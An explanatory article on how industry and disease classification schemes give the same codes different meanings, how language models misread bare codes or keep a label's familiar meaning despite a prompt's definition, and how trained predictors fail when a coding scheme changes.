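# How AI agents misread data labelled under another institution's categories

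## How two institutions come to label the same thing differently

Hospitals, statistical offices, firms and ministries sort their records into categories, such as diagnoses, occupations, industries and types of waste. A classification scheme (a "scheme" from here on) is an institution's list of these categories. Each category has a code that identifies it, a label name, which is its short title, and a definition, which states what it covers. Two institutions can use the same code for different things, or different codes for the same thing, so people who combine their data have long had to work out which categories match. Software now does part of that work. In an agent pipeline, a language model retrieves data, calls tools, writes code and acts on the results, and a person may never look at the records.

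Industry statistics supply a compact example. Statistical offices label firms and factories by industry, often with a four-digit code. If each revision counts as a scheme of its own, the code 3821 has four meanings across these five official schemes:

| Scheme | Code | Label name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISIC Rev. 2 (1968) | 3821 | Manufacture of engines and turbines |
| US SIC (1987) | 3821 | Laboratory apparatus and furniture |
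| ISIC Rev. 4 | 3821 | Treatment and disposal of non-hazardous waste |
| NACE Rev. 2 | 38.21 | Treatment and disposal of non-hazardous waste |
| NACE Rev. 2.1 | 38.21 | Materials recovery |

The United Nations adopted the International Standard Industrial Classification (ISIC) in 1948 and has revised it several times. NACE, the European Union's counterpart, derives from ISIC. American agencies used the Standard Industrial Classification (SIC) before they began moving to a joint North American scheme in 1997.

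The match between ISIC Rev. 4 and NACE Rev. 2 is deliberate. *Regulation (EC) No 1893/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), the law that introduced NACE Rev. 2, prints the corresponding ISIC code beside each class. Engine makers had the code 3821 in the second revision of ISIC. The United Nations' *International Standard Industrial Classification of All Economic Activities, Third Revision* (1990) includes tables linking the two revisions, which show 3821 becoming 2911. The third revision put waste disposal in class 9000, along with sewage and street sweeping. The newest meaning of 38.21, materials recovery, comes from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/137* (2023), which replaced the list of NACE classes with Rev. 2.1.

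National schemes do not always follow the international one, ISIC Rev. 4. The Philippine Statistics Authority's *Treatment and disposal of non-hazardous waste* gives code 3821 the same name as ISIC Rev. 4 does, and includes landfills, incineration and composting under it. Stats SA's *Major divisions, divisions and major groups*, the South African list, uses group 382 for the manufacture of vehicle bodies, trailers and semi-trailers.

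The source scheme is the one the data's coder used, and the target scheme is the one the reader or model uses. For example, someone who reads a 1975 file of factory output coded in ISIC Rev. 2 (the source scheme) as if it were coded in Rev. 4 (the target scheme) will mistake turbine makers for landfill operators.

### The kinds of mismatch

Looking up a code in another institution's scheme reveals a mismatch only if that scheme lacks the code, because the lookup then fails and somebody has to find out why. If the scheme contains the code, the lookup succeeds even when the coder meant something else by it.

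The code 3821 is a homonym, a code or label name that two schemes use for different things. The four digits don't show which scheme they belong to. The dot in 38.21 suggests NACE, but it doesn't distinguish Rev. 2 from Rev. 2.1, and it disappears from any file that stores codes as plain numbers. Homonyms also occur at coarser levels. The letter K headed financial and insurance activities in NACE Rev. 2 but heads telecommunications and computing in Rev. 2.1.

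A change is harder to spot when a category keeps its name but its boundary moves. Section F of NACE is called "Construction" in both Rev. 2 and Rev. 2.1, but Rev. 2 includes the development of building projects there (class 41.10), while Rev. 2.1 moves it to real estate (class 68.12). A property developer's turnover therefore leaves "Construction" even though the developer's work has not changed, and neither the section's letter nor its name shows this. Similarly, ISIC Rev. 2 counted makers of marine engines under shipbuilding (3841), so its "engines and turbines" category excluded ships' engines, whereas class 2911 in Rev. 3 includes them.

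Schemes also differ in granularity, with one using a single category where another uses several. ISIC Rev. 4 has one class for materials recovery, 3830, which NACE Rev. 2 divides into the dismantling of wrecks (38.31) and the recovery of sorted materials (38.32). The code usually reveals this kind of mismatch, as it does here because NACE has no class 38.30. Huang (2026) gives another example in *Crossmaps*, a framework for converting statistics from one scheme to another: older national accounts may report Belgium and Luxembourg together as BLX, a code that does not appear in a list with separate entries for BEL and LUX. But codes can also match by chance. ISIC Rev. 4 has a class 4100 that covers both the development and the construction of buildings, while class 41.00 in NACE Rev. 2.1 covers only construction. A program that matches on digits will pair the two and report no problem.

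Almost every scheme has residual categories, usually with "other" or "n.e.c." (not elsewhere classified) in the name. They hold whatever the other categories leave out, so their contents change whenever the other categories do. ISIC Rev. 2 collected miscellaneous manufacturing in class 3909. When the United Nations drew up Rev. 3, it spread that class over eight others. Carbon paper went to the paper classes, artists' colours to paints, and children's bicycles to bicycles. What remained, including pens, umbrellas and tobacco pipes, went to a new residual class, 3699, along with linoleum, riding whips, candles, vacuum flasks and baby carriages from elsewhere in the old scheme. "Other manufacturing" therefore covers different goods in the two revisions. Looking up code 3909 in Rev. 3 would at least fail, but looking up 3699 would succeed even if the data came from Rev. 2, where 3699 was the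 residual class for non-metallic mineral products such as glass wool and asbestos goods.

Several of these examples come from one institution revising its own scheme. The scheme keeps its name, often with only a small number after it, and the old and new versions are used side by side for years. In Europe, NACE Rev. 2.1 generally applies to data for periods from January 2025, but the European Commission set later dates for many fields: 2026 for the labour force survey and waste statistics, 2027 for accidents at work, 2028 for labour costs, and 2031 for the health survey. Group 38.2 changed from "waste treatment and disposal" in Rev. 2 to "waste recovery" in Rev. 2.1, while group 38.3 changed from "materials recovery" to "waste disposal without recovery". An analyst who calculated the 2026 accident rate for group 38.2 using European accident data and the labour force survey would divide accidents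 in waste treatment and disposal by workers in waste recovery.

Some registries mark the version in the code itself. Eionet (2025), the European environmental information network, keeps a list of codes from both NACE revisions for its registry of industrial sites. It puts the section letter in front of the new codes, as in E.38.21, so that users can tell them from the old ones. This marking is fragile because section E covers waste in both revisions, so the letter distinguishes them only by convention. A script that strips each code down to its digits also removes the marking.

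Revising a list of occupations can also change what an existing label covers. Suppose, to use Huang's example, that a statistical office adds "data scientist" to its list. An analyst who looks up the new code in the old scheme will find no match, which is a useful warning. "Statistician" will still match, although the category has lost the people who now choose the new title. The analyst's conclusion about whether statistics has grown or shrunk as an occupation then depends on what they assume those people would have called themselves before. Such assumptions can be hard to trace. For a study of robots and the Danish labour market, the economist Anders Humlum had to link occupation codes from 1988 to codes from 2008, but Denmark had published no official concordance table (a table that links the categories of two schemes) for them. Humlum built one from several published tables and from changes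 in workers' recorded job codes. Huang points out that the detailed notes on it are in a separate document on Humlum's website, not in the paper or its appendix.

Two files can share codes and definitions and still count different things. In *Synergy in the Knowledge Base of U.S. Innovation Systems*, Leydesdorff, Wagner and colleagues (2019) analysed about 8.1 million American companies, using NACE codes from a commercial database. They counted companies as the database defines them, which they call a major limitation. Many official American statistics instead count establishments, which are single places of business. A company that runs a turbine factory and a landfill is one record with one main industry in a file of companies, but two records with two industries in a file of establishments. The codes are correct in both files, but you can't tell from them which kind of unit was counted.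 The United Nations Statistical Commission recognised this difficulty and asked that the introduction to ISIC Rev. 3 distinguish the ideal unit from the one that statistical offices can use in practice, and the unit an office describes from the unit that fills in the form.

Finally, offices can agree on scheme, definitions and units and still code differently, because their staff or software settle doubtful cases in different ways. A plant that sorts rubbish and burns what is left could go into either of two classes, depending on which activity a coder takes to be the main one. Even within one office, checking sometimes changes the recorded category. *Streamlining business functions in official statistical production with Machine Learning* (Barragán, Pérez-Bote and colleagues, 2025) describes work at Spain's statistical office, where a model estimates, for each respondent to a health survey,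 the probability that the recorded "social class" is wrong. The office derives social class from the occupation code, and the model learns from past records for which it has both the raw and the corrected value. This is only indirect evidence, because it concerns error inside one institution, but it makes it unlikely that two offices with separate training and software would code alike. Someone has to code the same records twice to find such a difference, because it would not show in the code, the name or the definition.

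### Why the schemes differ

In most of these cases, neither institution has made a mistake. For example, some incinerators burn household waste and sell the electricity. Under the definition that the Philippine Statistics Authority uses for 3821, burning non-hazardous waste is treatment and disposal whether or not it produces power. That grouping is sensible for a broad picture of who handles a country's waste. NACE Rev. 2.1 separates energy recovery (38.22) from incineration without it (38.31), which suits anyone who wants to know how much waste yields something useful.

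European law already makes a similar distinction. Eionet's *Treatment operations* explains that the Waste Framework Directive lists recovery and disposal operations separately, and that member states report their waste figures on that basis. A landfill counts as disposal even if its operator captures the gas for energy. An office that reports under the directive has to classify it that way, regardless of which category a chemist or an economist would prefer.

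Law also determines which scheme an office may use. *Regulation (EC) No 1893/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* requires member states to produce their statistics by economic activity in NACE Rev. 2 or a national scheme derived from it. The United Nations has less power over its members, and when it adopted ISIC Rev. 3 it recommended the scheme with whatever modifications national needs required, provided that the framework stayed intact. The North American scheme that replaced the SIC follows a different principle, grouping units by how they produce things. As Leydesdorff and colleagues note, its structure therefore departs substantially from ISIC's.

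Money has a similar effect in medicine. American hospitals report diagnoses to insurers using a national modification of the World Health Organization's disease classification. This version is far more detailed than the international one, and the codes affect what the insurer pays. A hospital paid this way has reason to record secondary conditions that a hospital on a fixed budget might leave out, so payment shapes coding habits as well as the scheme. Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star argue more generally in *Sorting Things Out* (1999) that every category favours some point of view and leaves another out, and the disease classification is one of their main cases.

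The remaining differences come from revisions made over time. Economies change, and a list from 1968 had little room for computers or for the many kinds of service firm that appeared later. The United Nations gave both as reasons for the third revision of ISIC, which took a decade of meetings among experts from different economic systems. Its preface acknowledges that the text may not match the views of any single expert or member state, and elsewhere the volume describes statistical classifications in general as reflecting "a host of compromises" between theory and practice. At each revision the Statistical Commission asked for as much continuity with the previous version as the changes allowed, but the numbering still changed. Once waste management had its own division, the digits that had belonged to engines were free for reuse. *The draft revised structure of the International Standard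 Industrial Classification* (UN Statistical Commission, 2022) sets out further changes, to Rev. 4, that went to member states and other users for consultation in January 2022.

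## How a language model assigns the wrong meaning to a code or label

A language model can give a meaning for a code such as 3821 without looking it up, because its training text included many codes next to their names. If the prompt (the text that a user or program gives the model) contains no definition, the model supplies a meaning from memory, which may be wrong or may belong to another scheme. Even when the prompt defines a label, the model may still answer according to the label's familiar meaning. *When Models Ignore Definitions* (Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues, 2026) calls this error semantic override.

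Researchers have studied both errors mostly on open models (ones anyone can download and run) with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. These models are well behind the strongest ones of late 2026, so each result is limited evidence about how those behave.

### Recalling the meaning of a bare code

One published test happens to involve 3821. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *A Graph-Retrieval-Augmented Generation Framework Enhances Decision-Making in the Circular Economy*, built a system that helps factories find users for their waste. One of their test questions asked which product code covers the output of firms under NACE code 3821, and most of the replies also stated what 3821 means. Zhao and colleagues put the question to three models on its own, and then again with the results of a simple text search of their database. The search results contained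 nothing about the code. The models gave it these meanings:

| Model | Question alone | With search results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) | Renting of air transport equipment | Manufacture of bicycles and invalid carriages |
| QwQ (32 billion) | Manufacture of semiconductors and discrete components | Manufacture of office, accounting and computing machinery |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama (70 billion) | Waste collection | Waste treatment and disposal |

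In NACE Rev. 2, class 3821 covers the treatment and disposal of non-hazardous waste, so only the DeepSeek model came close. Llama and QwQ each gave the code two unrelated meanings. None of the wrong answers matches what 3821 means in another scheme, such as engines and turbines, so the models were not simply reading the code under an older revision. However, three of the names they gave belong to other classes in the third revision of ISIC: renting of air transport equipment (7113), bicycles and invalid carriages (3592), and office, accounting and computing machinery (3000). The models seem to have learned the names of industrial classes better than the codes that go with them.

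The errors are hard to spot because each answer looks like an entry from an official list. Llama's first reply even cited the European Commission's website. A single question isn't enough to establish how often this happens, though. Zhao and colleagues also ran the models at a setting that adds some randomness, so repeating the question might produce other names.

In *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders* (2024), Ali Soroush and colleagues gave several models the official descriptions of diagnoses and procedures and asked for the matching codes. GPT-4, the best of those models but now several generations old, returned the exact code for fewer than half of the descriptions in each coding scheme.

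*Probing the Intrinsic Effectiveness of Large Language Models for Medical Classifications* (Lunardi, Roitero and Della Mea, 2026) tested whether eight open models could give the code for an official description and the description for a code. The models could not look anything up, because the aim was to measure what they had retained from training. Llama-3.1-70B did best overall. It gave the right code for 31.9% of the 12,542 entries tested from ICD-10, the tenth revision of the World Health Organization's disease classification, and for 28.0% of entries in a drug classification, but for only 0.3% of entries in ICD-11, the eleventh revision.

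Lunardi and colleagues link the near-total failure on ICD-11 to its recency, since little text about it would have been available for training. If they are right, models will usually make fewer errors with an outgoing scheme than with its replacement. They would likewise make more errors with NACE Rev. 2.1 than with Rev. 2, although the study did not test industry codes.

The models did worse at going from code to description, which is the direction anyone reading coded data needs. Llama-3.1-70B reproduced the official wording for 2,131 ICD-10 codes, or 17%, though this test is strict because it counts a good paraphrase as a failure. For 1,189 of those codes, the model had failed to produce the code when given the description, so it got only 942 entries, 7.5% of the total, right both ways. Lunardi and colleagues suggest that this mismatch reflects the reversal curse, a known weakness in which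 a language model that has learned "A is B" often can't produce "B is A". Asking a model to translate its own answer back is therefore a poor check, since the model may fail to do so even when the answer is correct.

Lunardi and colleagues counted the steps between each wrong code and the right one in the tree of categories. For ICD-10, the average was between 2.9 and 4.8 steps, depending on the model, out of a possible maximum of 14. Across all schemes and settings, the wrong codes were significantly closer to the right ones than random codes were in 290 of 320 comparisons. A hospital would more easily notice a fracture coded as a tropical infection than one coded as a closely related type of fracture.

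Looking up the code solves this problem if the table belongs to the scheme the coder used. The pipeline can then put the right definition in the prompt, though the model may not apply it.

### Keeping the familiar meaning despite a definition

Most of the evidence comes from political science, where researchers use language models to sort news reports and party programmes into categories. They give the model a codebook, which lists the labels with their definitions and rules for doubtful cases. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, point out that "protest" means different things in two of these codebooks. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records demonstrations in the United States, counts rallies in support of a person or issue as protests, but CAMEO, a scheme for coding political events, excludes gatherings in support of a person or policy. A model that relies on a general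 idea of protest will therefore misapply at least one of these definitions.

Accuracy alone can't show whether a model is applying the definitions, because the label name, the definition and any examples normally point to the same answer. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, devised an audit that makes them disagree. They used three collections of texts that Halterman and Keith had prepared: American protest reports (eight categories), reports of political violence in Pakistan (12 categories) and sentences from party manifestos (49 categories). People had already coded every text. The audit works as follows:

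1. Write the codebook as a list of pairs, each with a label and its definition.
2. Move every definition to a different label, so that no label keeps its own. The wording of the definitions stays the same.
3. Give the model the altered codebook and a text, and ask for a label.
4. Score the answer as "definition" if it is the label that now carries the fitting definition, as "original" if it is the label that human coders chose, as "other" if it is some other valid label, and as "invalid" if it is no label at all.

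Suppose that the definition of a riot now stands under the label ASSASSINATION. For a report of two crowds fighting, ASSASSINATION counts as following the definition, RIOT as keeping the original mapping, and TERRORISM as neither. Mishra and colleagues ran ten such rearrangements on 1,000 texts from each collection. Mistral-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, gave these results:

| Texts | Definition | Original | Other | Invalid |
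| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US protest reports | 10.75% | 55.80% | 32.35% | 1.10% |
| Political violence in Pakistan | 12.87% | 20.93% | 65.34% | 0.86% |
| Party manifestos | 3.24% | 30.25% | 57.94% | 8.57% |

In all three collections, the model kept the original mapping more often than it followed the new definitions. On the protest reports, it followed them no more often than a random choice among the eight labels would, which is 12.5% of the time.

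For Pakistan, two thirds of the answers matched neither mapping. Part of this is ordinary error, since Mistral-7B scored only about 0.55 on these reports even with an unaltered codebook. (The score is F1, which combines the share of a label's assignments that are correct with the share of its true cases that the model finds; 1 is perfect.) But only about a fifth of the answers kept the original label once the definitions had moved, so the altered codebook clearly had an effect, even though it usually didn't lead the model to the new label. It would therefore be too simple to say that the model ignored the definitions. Mishra and colleagues say that their audit shows which mapping an answer matches, but not why.

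A larger model was not consistently better. Mishra and colleagues ran a smaller version of the audit on Llama-3.3-70B, with one rearrangement and 200 texts per collection. The model followed the definitions in 24.5% of cases on both the protest and the Pakistan reports. It kept the original label in 57.0% of cases on the protest reports and 45.0% on the Pakistan reports. On the manifestos it never followed the definitions, and it kept the original label in 49.5% of cases.

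One could object that no institution would define an assassination as a riot, so a sensible reader might assume a printing error. Mishra and colleagues present the rearrangements as a diagnostic stress test and note that they don't test whether a model can learn a new boundary between categories. Institutions do sometimes reassign codes this drastically, as when 3821 changed from engines to waste. When a label is a name, its meaning usually changes less, as when property development moved out of "Construction". The familiar meaning would then still be right for most records, so semantic override would cause fewer errors than in the audit, but they would be harder to find.

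Another possible remedy is fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on examples of the task. Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the human-coded texts of each collection and repeated the audit. In all six pairings of model and collection, fine-tuning raised both accuracy under the normal codebook and agreement with the original labels under the altered codebooks, the latter by 4.63 to 29.44 percentage points. Agreement with the definitions fell for both models on the protest reports and rose reliably only for Llama on the manifestos, by 1.96 points.

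The likely explanation is that every training text came with its original label, so a model could improve by learning to go straight from text to label without using the definition. Both models shifted most towards the original labels on the Pakistan reports, which had by far the most training examples. Fine-tuning a model on an office's archive will probably make it more accurate under the old scheme but no more responsive to a new one.

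### Examples that carry their own scheme

Users often put coded examples, which researchers call demonstrations, in the prompt. A common method is to search past records for the texts most similar to the new one and show the model how people coded them. On the Pakistan reports, this raised Mistral-7B's F1 from 0.548 to 0.774.

To find out what the examples contribute, Mishra and colleagues exchanged two labels on them, such as ASSASSINATION and TERRORISM, and left the texts and their order alone. They then looked at the cases where the model had previously chosen one of the two labels, and counted how often it switched to the other:

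| Texts | Mistral-7B, examples only | Mistral-7B, with codebook | Llama-3.3-70B, examples only | Llama-3.3-70B, with codebook |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US protest reports | 64% | 44% | 69% | 20% |
| Political violence in Pakistan | 70% | 65% | 89% | 79% |
| Party manifestos | 45% | 26% | 71% | 9% |

Adding the correct codebook protected Llama well on the protest reports and the manifestos, but hardly at all on the Pakistan reports. The Pakistan prompts contained 20 examples, compared with ten for the protest reports and eight for the manifestos, and their examples agreed with one another more often. This may be why the codebook was less able to outweigh the examples, although the experiment did not vary their number and agreement separately.

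The examples can also help a model apply a new labelling scheme. When Mishra and colleagues moved every definition to a new label and left the old labels on the examples, Mistral-7B's average F1 against the new mapping was between 0.021 and 0.025. Relabelling the examples to match the definitions raised it to between 0.485 and 0.704.

The examples may have raised accuracy without leading the model to apply the definitions. Mishra and colleagues also tested a method that uses no language model and assigns each text the most common label among the similar past texts. On the manifestos and the Pakistan reports, this method recovered between 74% and 93% of the accuracy that the examples had added for Mistral-7B. When given examples, the model may therefore be largely copying the majority label. An office that updates its definitions but keeps its old coded examples may continue to get results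 in the old scheme.

A label's name also influences how a model applies it. In one version of their experiment, Mishra and colleagues swapped the definitions of two labels but kept examples that followed the old scheme. When they replaced the familiar label names with neutral identifiers, Mistral-7B's F1 against the new definitions rose from 0.221 to 0.480 on the protest reports, and Llama-3.3-70B's rose from 0.279 to 0.454. Neither model gained more than 0.03 on the Pakistan reports. The names therefore accounted for much more of the problem with "protest" and "rally" than with "assassination" and "terrorism".

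Examples don't always override a label's familiar meaning. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave eight models of 1 to 12 billion parameters no codebook, only a few examples with systematically flipped labels, such as positive film reviews marked negative. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified 90.4% of short film reviews correctly without any examples. After eight flipped examples, 52.6% of its answers followed the flipped labels, which is close to chance. The examples disrupted the familiar meaning but did not replace it. Mishra and colleagues' examples may have had more effect because they were the texts most similar to the question, whereas Krishna Kumar drew his at random.

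Krishna Kumar's main result, a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, should not be treated as evidence, because the rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible.

Labels in examples also limit the answers a model gives. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, tested models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters without the extra training that turns a model into an assistant. In one experiment, examples describing animals carried nonsense labels such as "foo", "vex" and "orb". The models put 42% to 67% of their probability on the nonsense words, and less than 0.2% on "dog" when that was the right answer. Examples coded in a source scheme could likewise lead a model to answer in that scheme when the user wants another. Liu gives a figure for only one assistant model in its normal chat format, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The effect was weaker in that model,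 so it may be less of a problem in the products most people use.

### Longer definitions and the order of entries

A fuller codebook might help models that make poor use of short definitions. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested this on political events, using PLOVER, a scheme with 15 main categories. PLOVER's rules depend on details that the label names don't convey. When an activist announces a hunger strike against the security forces, the event is coded as THREATEN. Carrying out the strike is coded as PROTEST, and ending it after negotiations is coded as YIELD.

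He et al. compared three prompts on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each category, which gives rare categories as much weight as common ones. With label names alone, the models averaged 0.457. Short definitions and broad groupings raised this to 0.574, and adding examples, notes on boundaries and rules for easily confused categories raised it to 0.633. All four models did best with the fullest codebook. Small models therefore benefit from definitions, at least when the definitions match the familiar meaning of the labels.

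He and colleagues then reversed the order of the codebook's entries without changing their wording. On a subset of 312 examples, 21.2% of the answers changed with the full codebook and 25.5% with the shorter one. Accuracy with the full codebook barely changed, from 0.619 to 0.625, so someone who checked only accuracy would have missed the changed labels. A researcher using those labels to count threats or protests could get different totals from the same news reports.

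They also renamed the labels in two ways. When they replaced the names with placeholders such as LABEL_1, the models scored 0.519 with the full codebook. When they reassigned the real names to other definitions, the score fell to 0.081. Both are F1 scores weighted by how common each category is, measured against the renamed labels. One possible explanation is that the models could apply the definitions unless a familiar name interfered.

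He and colleagues warn against that interpretation. Their prompts still used the original names in the instructions and some definitions, and the version with reassigned names also kept the original sample answers. A model could have scored badly by following the original names or answers, so the test can't separate the effect of a familiar meaning from the effect of a contradictory prompt.

A similar problem probably affects the audit by Mishra and colleagues, who moved codebook entries without rewriting them. The Pakistan codebook's entry for riots, as Halterman and Keith print it, begins "A riot is a violent clash", so it still contains the old name when it appears under a different label. The experiment with neutral identifiers gives better evidence that names matter, because it changes the names while keeping the definitions with their new categories. In that experiment, the effect for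 Mistral-7B was large in only one collection.

### How the two meanings compete inside the model

A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, so researchers can measure how strongly a familiar meaning influences it even when its final answer is correct. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, borrowed the method from a psychological test that J. Ridley Stroop published in 1935, in which people try to name the ink colour of a printed word such as "red". They find this harder when the ink is a different colour, such as green.

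In Wang's version, a prompt states that a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest", and asks for a word related to "doctor" using only that glossary. The answer that fits the glossary, the target *t*, is "forest". The distractor *d*, which fits the ordinary meaning, is "hospital". For a prompt *x*, Wang measures how strongly the model prefers the target:

S(x) = log P(t | x) − log P(d | x)

A control prompt replaces "doctor" with a word that has no strong associations, such as "class", and keeps "forest" and "hospital" as the two answers. The interference is the average preference over several neutral words minus the preference in the conflict prompt:

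Δ = average S(neutral prompts) − S(conflict prompt)

For Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, the neutral average was 16.64 and the conflict score was 8.03, so Δ was 8.61. These scores are natural logarithms, so the model gave "forest" about 17 million times the probability of "hospital" with a neutral word, but only about 3,000 times with "doctor". "Forest" remained more likely than "hospital" in both cases, so a test that only counts right answers would show no problem. However, a conflicting example or a misleading passage elsewhere in the prompt would have a smaller margin to overcome with "doctor".

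Wang tested 176 redefinitions in four prompt styles on 11 open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Average interference was positive in every model, ranging from 1.31 to 2.71. It was largest for arbitrary pairs such as doctor and forest (3.97) and smallest for opposites, such as defining "small" as "big" (1.16). Redefinitions that resemble technical glossaries, such as "thread" for a computer process, are the closest to the label names in a classification scheme, and they averaged 2.54.

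Wang also tested whether interference depends on how strong the familiar association is. Wang measured that strength by prompting the model, with no redefinition, for a word related to "doctor" and recording how much it preferred "hospital" to "forest". For the glossary-like redefinitions, each extra unit of preference went with 0.185 more units of interference. The figures were similar for arbitrary pairs (0.202) and words with several meanings (0.150). Wang found no reliable link for opposites.

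If this pattern holds for classification schemes, both kinds of error depend on how strongly a model has learned what a code or label means. A model with only a weak association between 3821 and its meaning is likely to misread the bare code but readily use a definition in the prompt. A definition of a word like "construction" should have less effect, because it has to compete with the usual meaning the model has learned. None of these studies tested this idea on official codes, though their results with neutral identifiers and placeholders are consistent with it.

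To see where the competition takes place, Wang used activation patching. As a model processes a prompt, it builds up a set of numbers, called activations, for each word. A researcher can record the activations from one prompt and insert them at chosen places while the model processes another. Wang took them from the neutral prompt, inserted them into the conflict prompt, and calculated how much of the lost preference for the target came back:

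R = (M patched − M conflict) / (M neutral − M conflict)

M is the target's score minus the distractor's, using the scores from which the model computes its probabilities. An R of 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. Inserting neutral activations at three places (the word being defined, the target word in the definition, and the word in the question) gave an average R between 0.92 and 1.06 in the five models tested. The best pair of places gave between 0.59 and 0.89.

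Near-complete recovery is partly expected, because the prompts contain different words at two of the three places, and inserting neutral activations there is nearly the same as restoring the neutral word. The target word is more informative because it is the same in both prompts. Wang kept the correct activations at the other two places and inserted activations for the target word from an unrelated item. Recovery fell in all 142 cases, and on average the model did worse than with no patching.

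The separate scores for the two words show why. The familiar answer's score dropped after both successful and unsuccessful patches, but the target's score dropped much further in the unsuccessful ones. The model therefore had to keep its support for the new meaning as well as suppress the familiar one. Wang notes that the unrelated items usually had a different target word, so the experiment doesn't establish whether the model lost the link between the word and its definition or received information about the wrong word.

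The patching results cover only opposites, in models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, with 14 items for one model and 32 for each of the others. Opposites are the only group in which the strength of the familiar association did not predict interference. The experiment shows how to undo the interference in those cases, but it doesn't explain why stronger associations cause more of it in the other groups.

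### Evidence from stronger models

Larger models may well do better. In Wang's data, interference was lower in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions, although the largest had only 9 billion parameters. Krishna Kumar cites earlier work by Jerry Wei and colleagues, who found that models the size of GPT-3, but not smaller ones, could eventually learn flipped labels from examples. But Llama-3.3-70B never followed the reassigned definitions on the manifestos.

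Thota and colleagues tested three commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on 30 short problems in logic and circuit design. Some of the problems give a standard symbol or component a new meaning. On those, Claude and ChatGPT scored 85.7% and Gemini 71.4%, which correspond to six and five correct answers out of seven. These figures are rough, because six out of seven is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 42% to over 99%, and because the overall scores for Claude and ChatGPT don't match their results for the separate groups of problems.

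The individual mistakes are more useful than the percentages. One problem defined AB, which normally means "A and B", as "A or B" (usually written A + B), but ChatGPT and Gemini simplified the expression under the usual rule. Another defined a NAND gate, a standard circuit component, as giving the output 1 only when both inputs are 1, which is how an AND gate behaves. Claude rejected this definition and used the standard one. Thota and colleagues count all of these as semantic override, but their consequences would differ. A user can see that Claude rejected the definition and can respond, whereas ChatGPT and Gemini gave ordinary-looking answers to a different problem.

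These studies show that capable commercial models can make this mistake on simple material, but not how often the strongest models of late 2026 make it with real classification schemes. The 10.75% figure for Mistral-7B can't be used as an estimate, because that model is small and old and the audit used extreme redefinitions. The results on seven logic problems don't establish that the risk is negligible either.

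Anyone who relies on such a model would have to measure its error on their own scheme, preferably with records whose category depends on which version of the scheme is used. For NACE, descriptions of property developers would work well, because a model that applies the definitions should stop placing them in "Construction" when the prompt changes from Rev. 2 to Rev. 2.1.

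## What happens to trained predictors when the coding scheme changes

Hospitals and insurers also use simpler models, called predictors, that take codes as inputs without their definitions and estimate things such as a patient's risk of dying or next year's medical costs. Training on past records gives each code a number (a coefficient). The code 401.9 means "unspecified essential hypertension" in the ninth revision of the World Health Organization's disease classification, but the predictor uses it only as a column in a table. When a hospital adopts a new scheme, that column may be empty or mark different patients, and the predictor still returns an estimate.

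### Why the old coefficients stop working

Let z stand for a patient's true condition, s for the scheme and x for the recorded code. Then:

x = g(z, s)

Here g covers everything that happens between the patient and the record: the definitions, the coders' habits and any software that groups the codes afterwards. The predictor estimates an outcome y, such as death within a year, from x. In effect it learns the average outcome among people who share a code:

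P(y | x, s) = Σ P(y | z) · P(z | x, s), summed over all conditions z

A new scheme doesn't affect P(y | z), the risk that comes with a condition. It does affect P(z | x, s), the mix of conditions behind a code. The relation between x and y can therefore change even though everyone is as ill as before and every illness is as dangerous. (This assumes that the scheme has no influence on the outcome itself, which would be wrong if y were an insurance payment or another code.)

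A change in population alters P(z) but not g. In the simplest case, known as covariate shift, some codes become more common but each code still carries the same risk. Analysts can correct for this by giving more weight to the training records that most resemble the new patients. This correction fails when the coding scheme changes, because reweighting the old records doesn't change what their codes mean.

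Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose that 1,000 people have the code D, for diabetes. Of these, 800 have no complications and a 5% risk of a hospital stay in the coming year, while 200 have complications and a 30% risk, so the average is 10%. People without diabetes have a risk of 4%. The fitted model starts everyone at 4% and adds a coefficient of 6 percentage points for D. A new scheme then keeps D for diabetes without complications and creates a code E for diabetes with them. The old model has no coefficient for E, so it treats those patients as if they had no diabetes at all:

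| Patients | Number | True risk | Predicted, old scheme | Predicted, new scheme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diabetes without complications | 800 | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Diabetes with complications | 200 | 30% | 10% | 4% |

The model now ranks the sickest patients lowest, but this error is hard to detect from the total. The model predicts 88 hospital stays when about 100 will occur, and chance alone could produce a gap that size, since the yearly total would typically vary by about nine.

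Suppose instead that the scheme stays the same and the number of people with complications rises from 200 to 400 out of the 1,000. The average risk under D goes from 10% to 15%, and the coefficient of 6 points is wrong again. But about 150 people now go to hospital, compared with 100 when only the scheme changed. So if the codes shift suddenly but admissions and deaths do not, that suggests the scheme changed.

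A model refitted to records in the new scheme would do better than the old one, because it would learn to assign 1 point to D and 26 to E. But no such records exist on the day of the change. Until they do, the hospital can count D and E together, which restores the old variable exactly. Concordance tables do the same for whole schemes, though few real splits can be reversed this exactly.

### The American changeover of 2015

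On 1 October 2015, American hospitals and doctors switched from ICD-9-CM, the US version of the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, to ICD-10-CM for recording diagnoses. The number of diagnosis codes rose from about 14,000 to about 70,000, and only 5% of the old codes map one-to-one to a new code. A jump in recorded disease that month mostly reflects the change in coding, since the population's health didn't change overnight.

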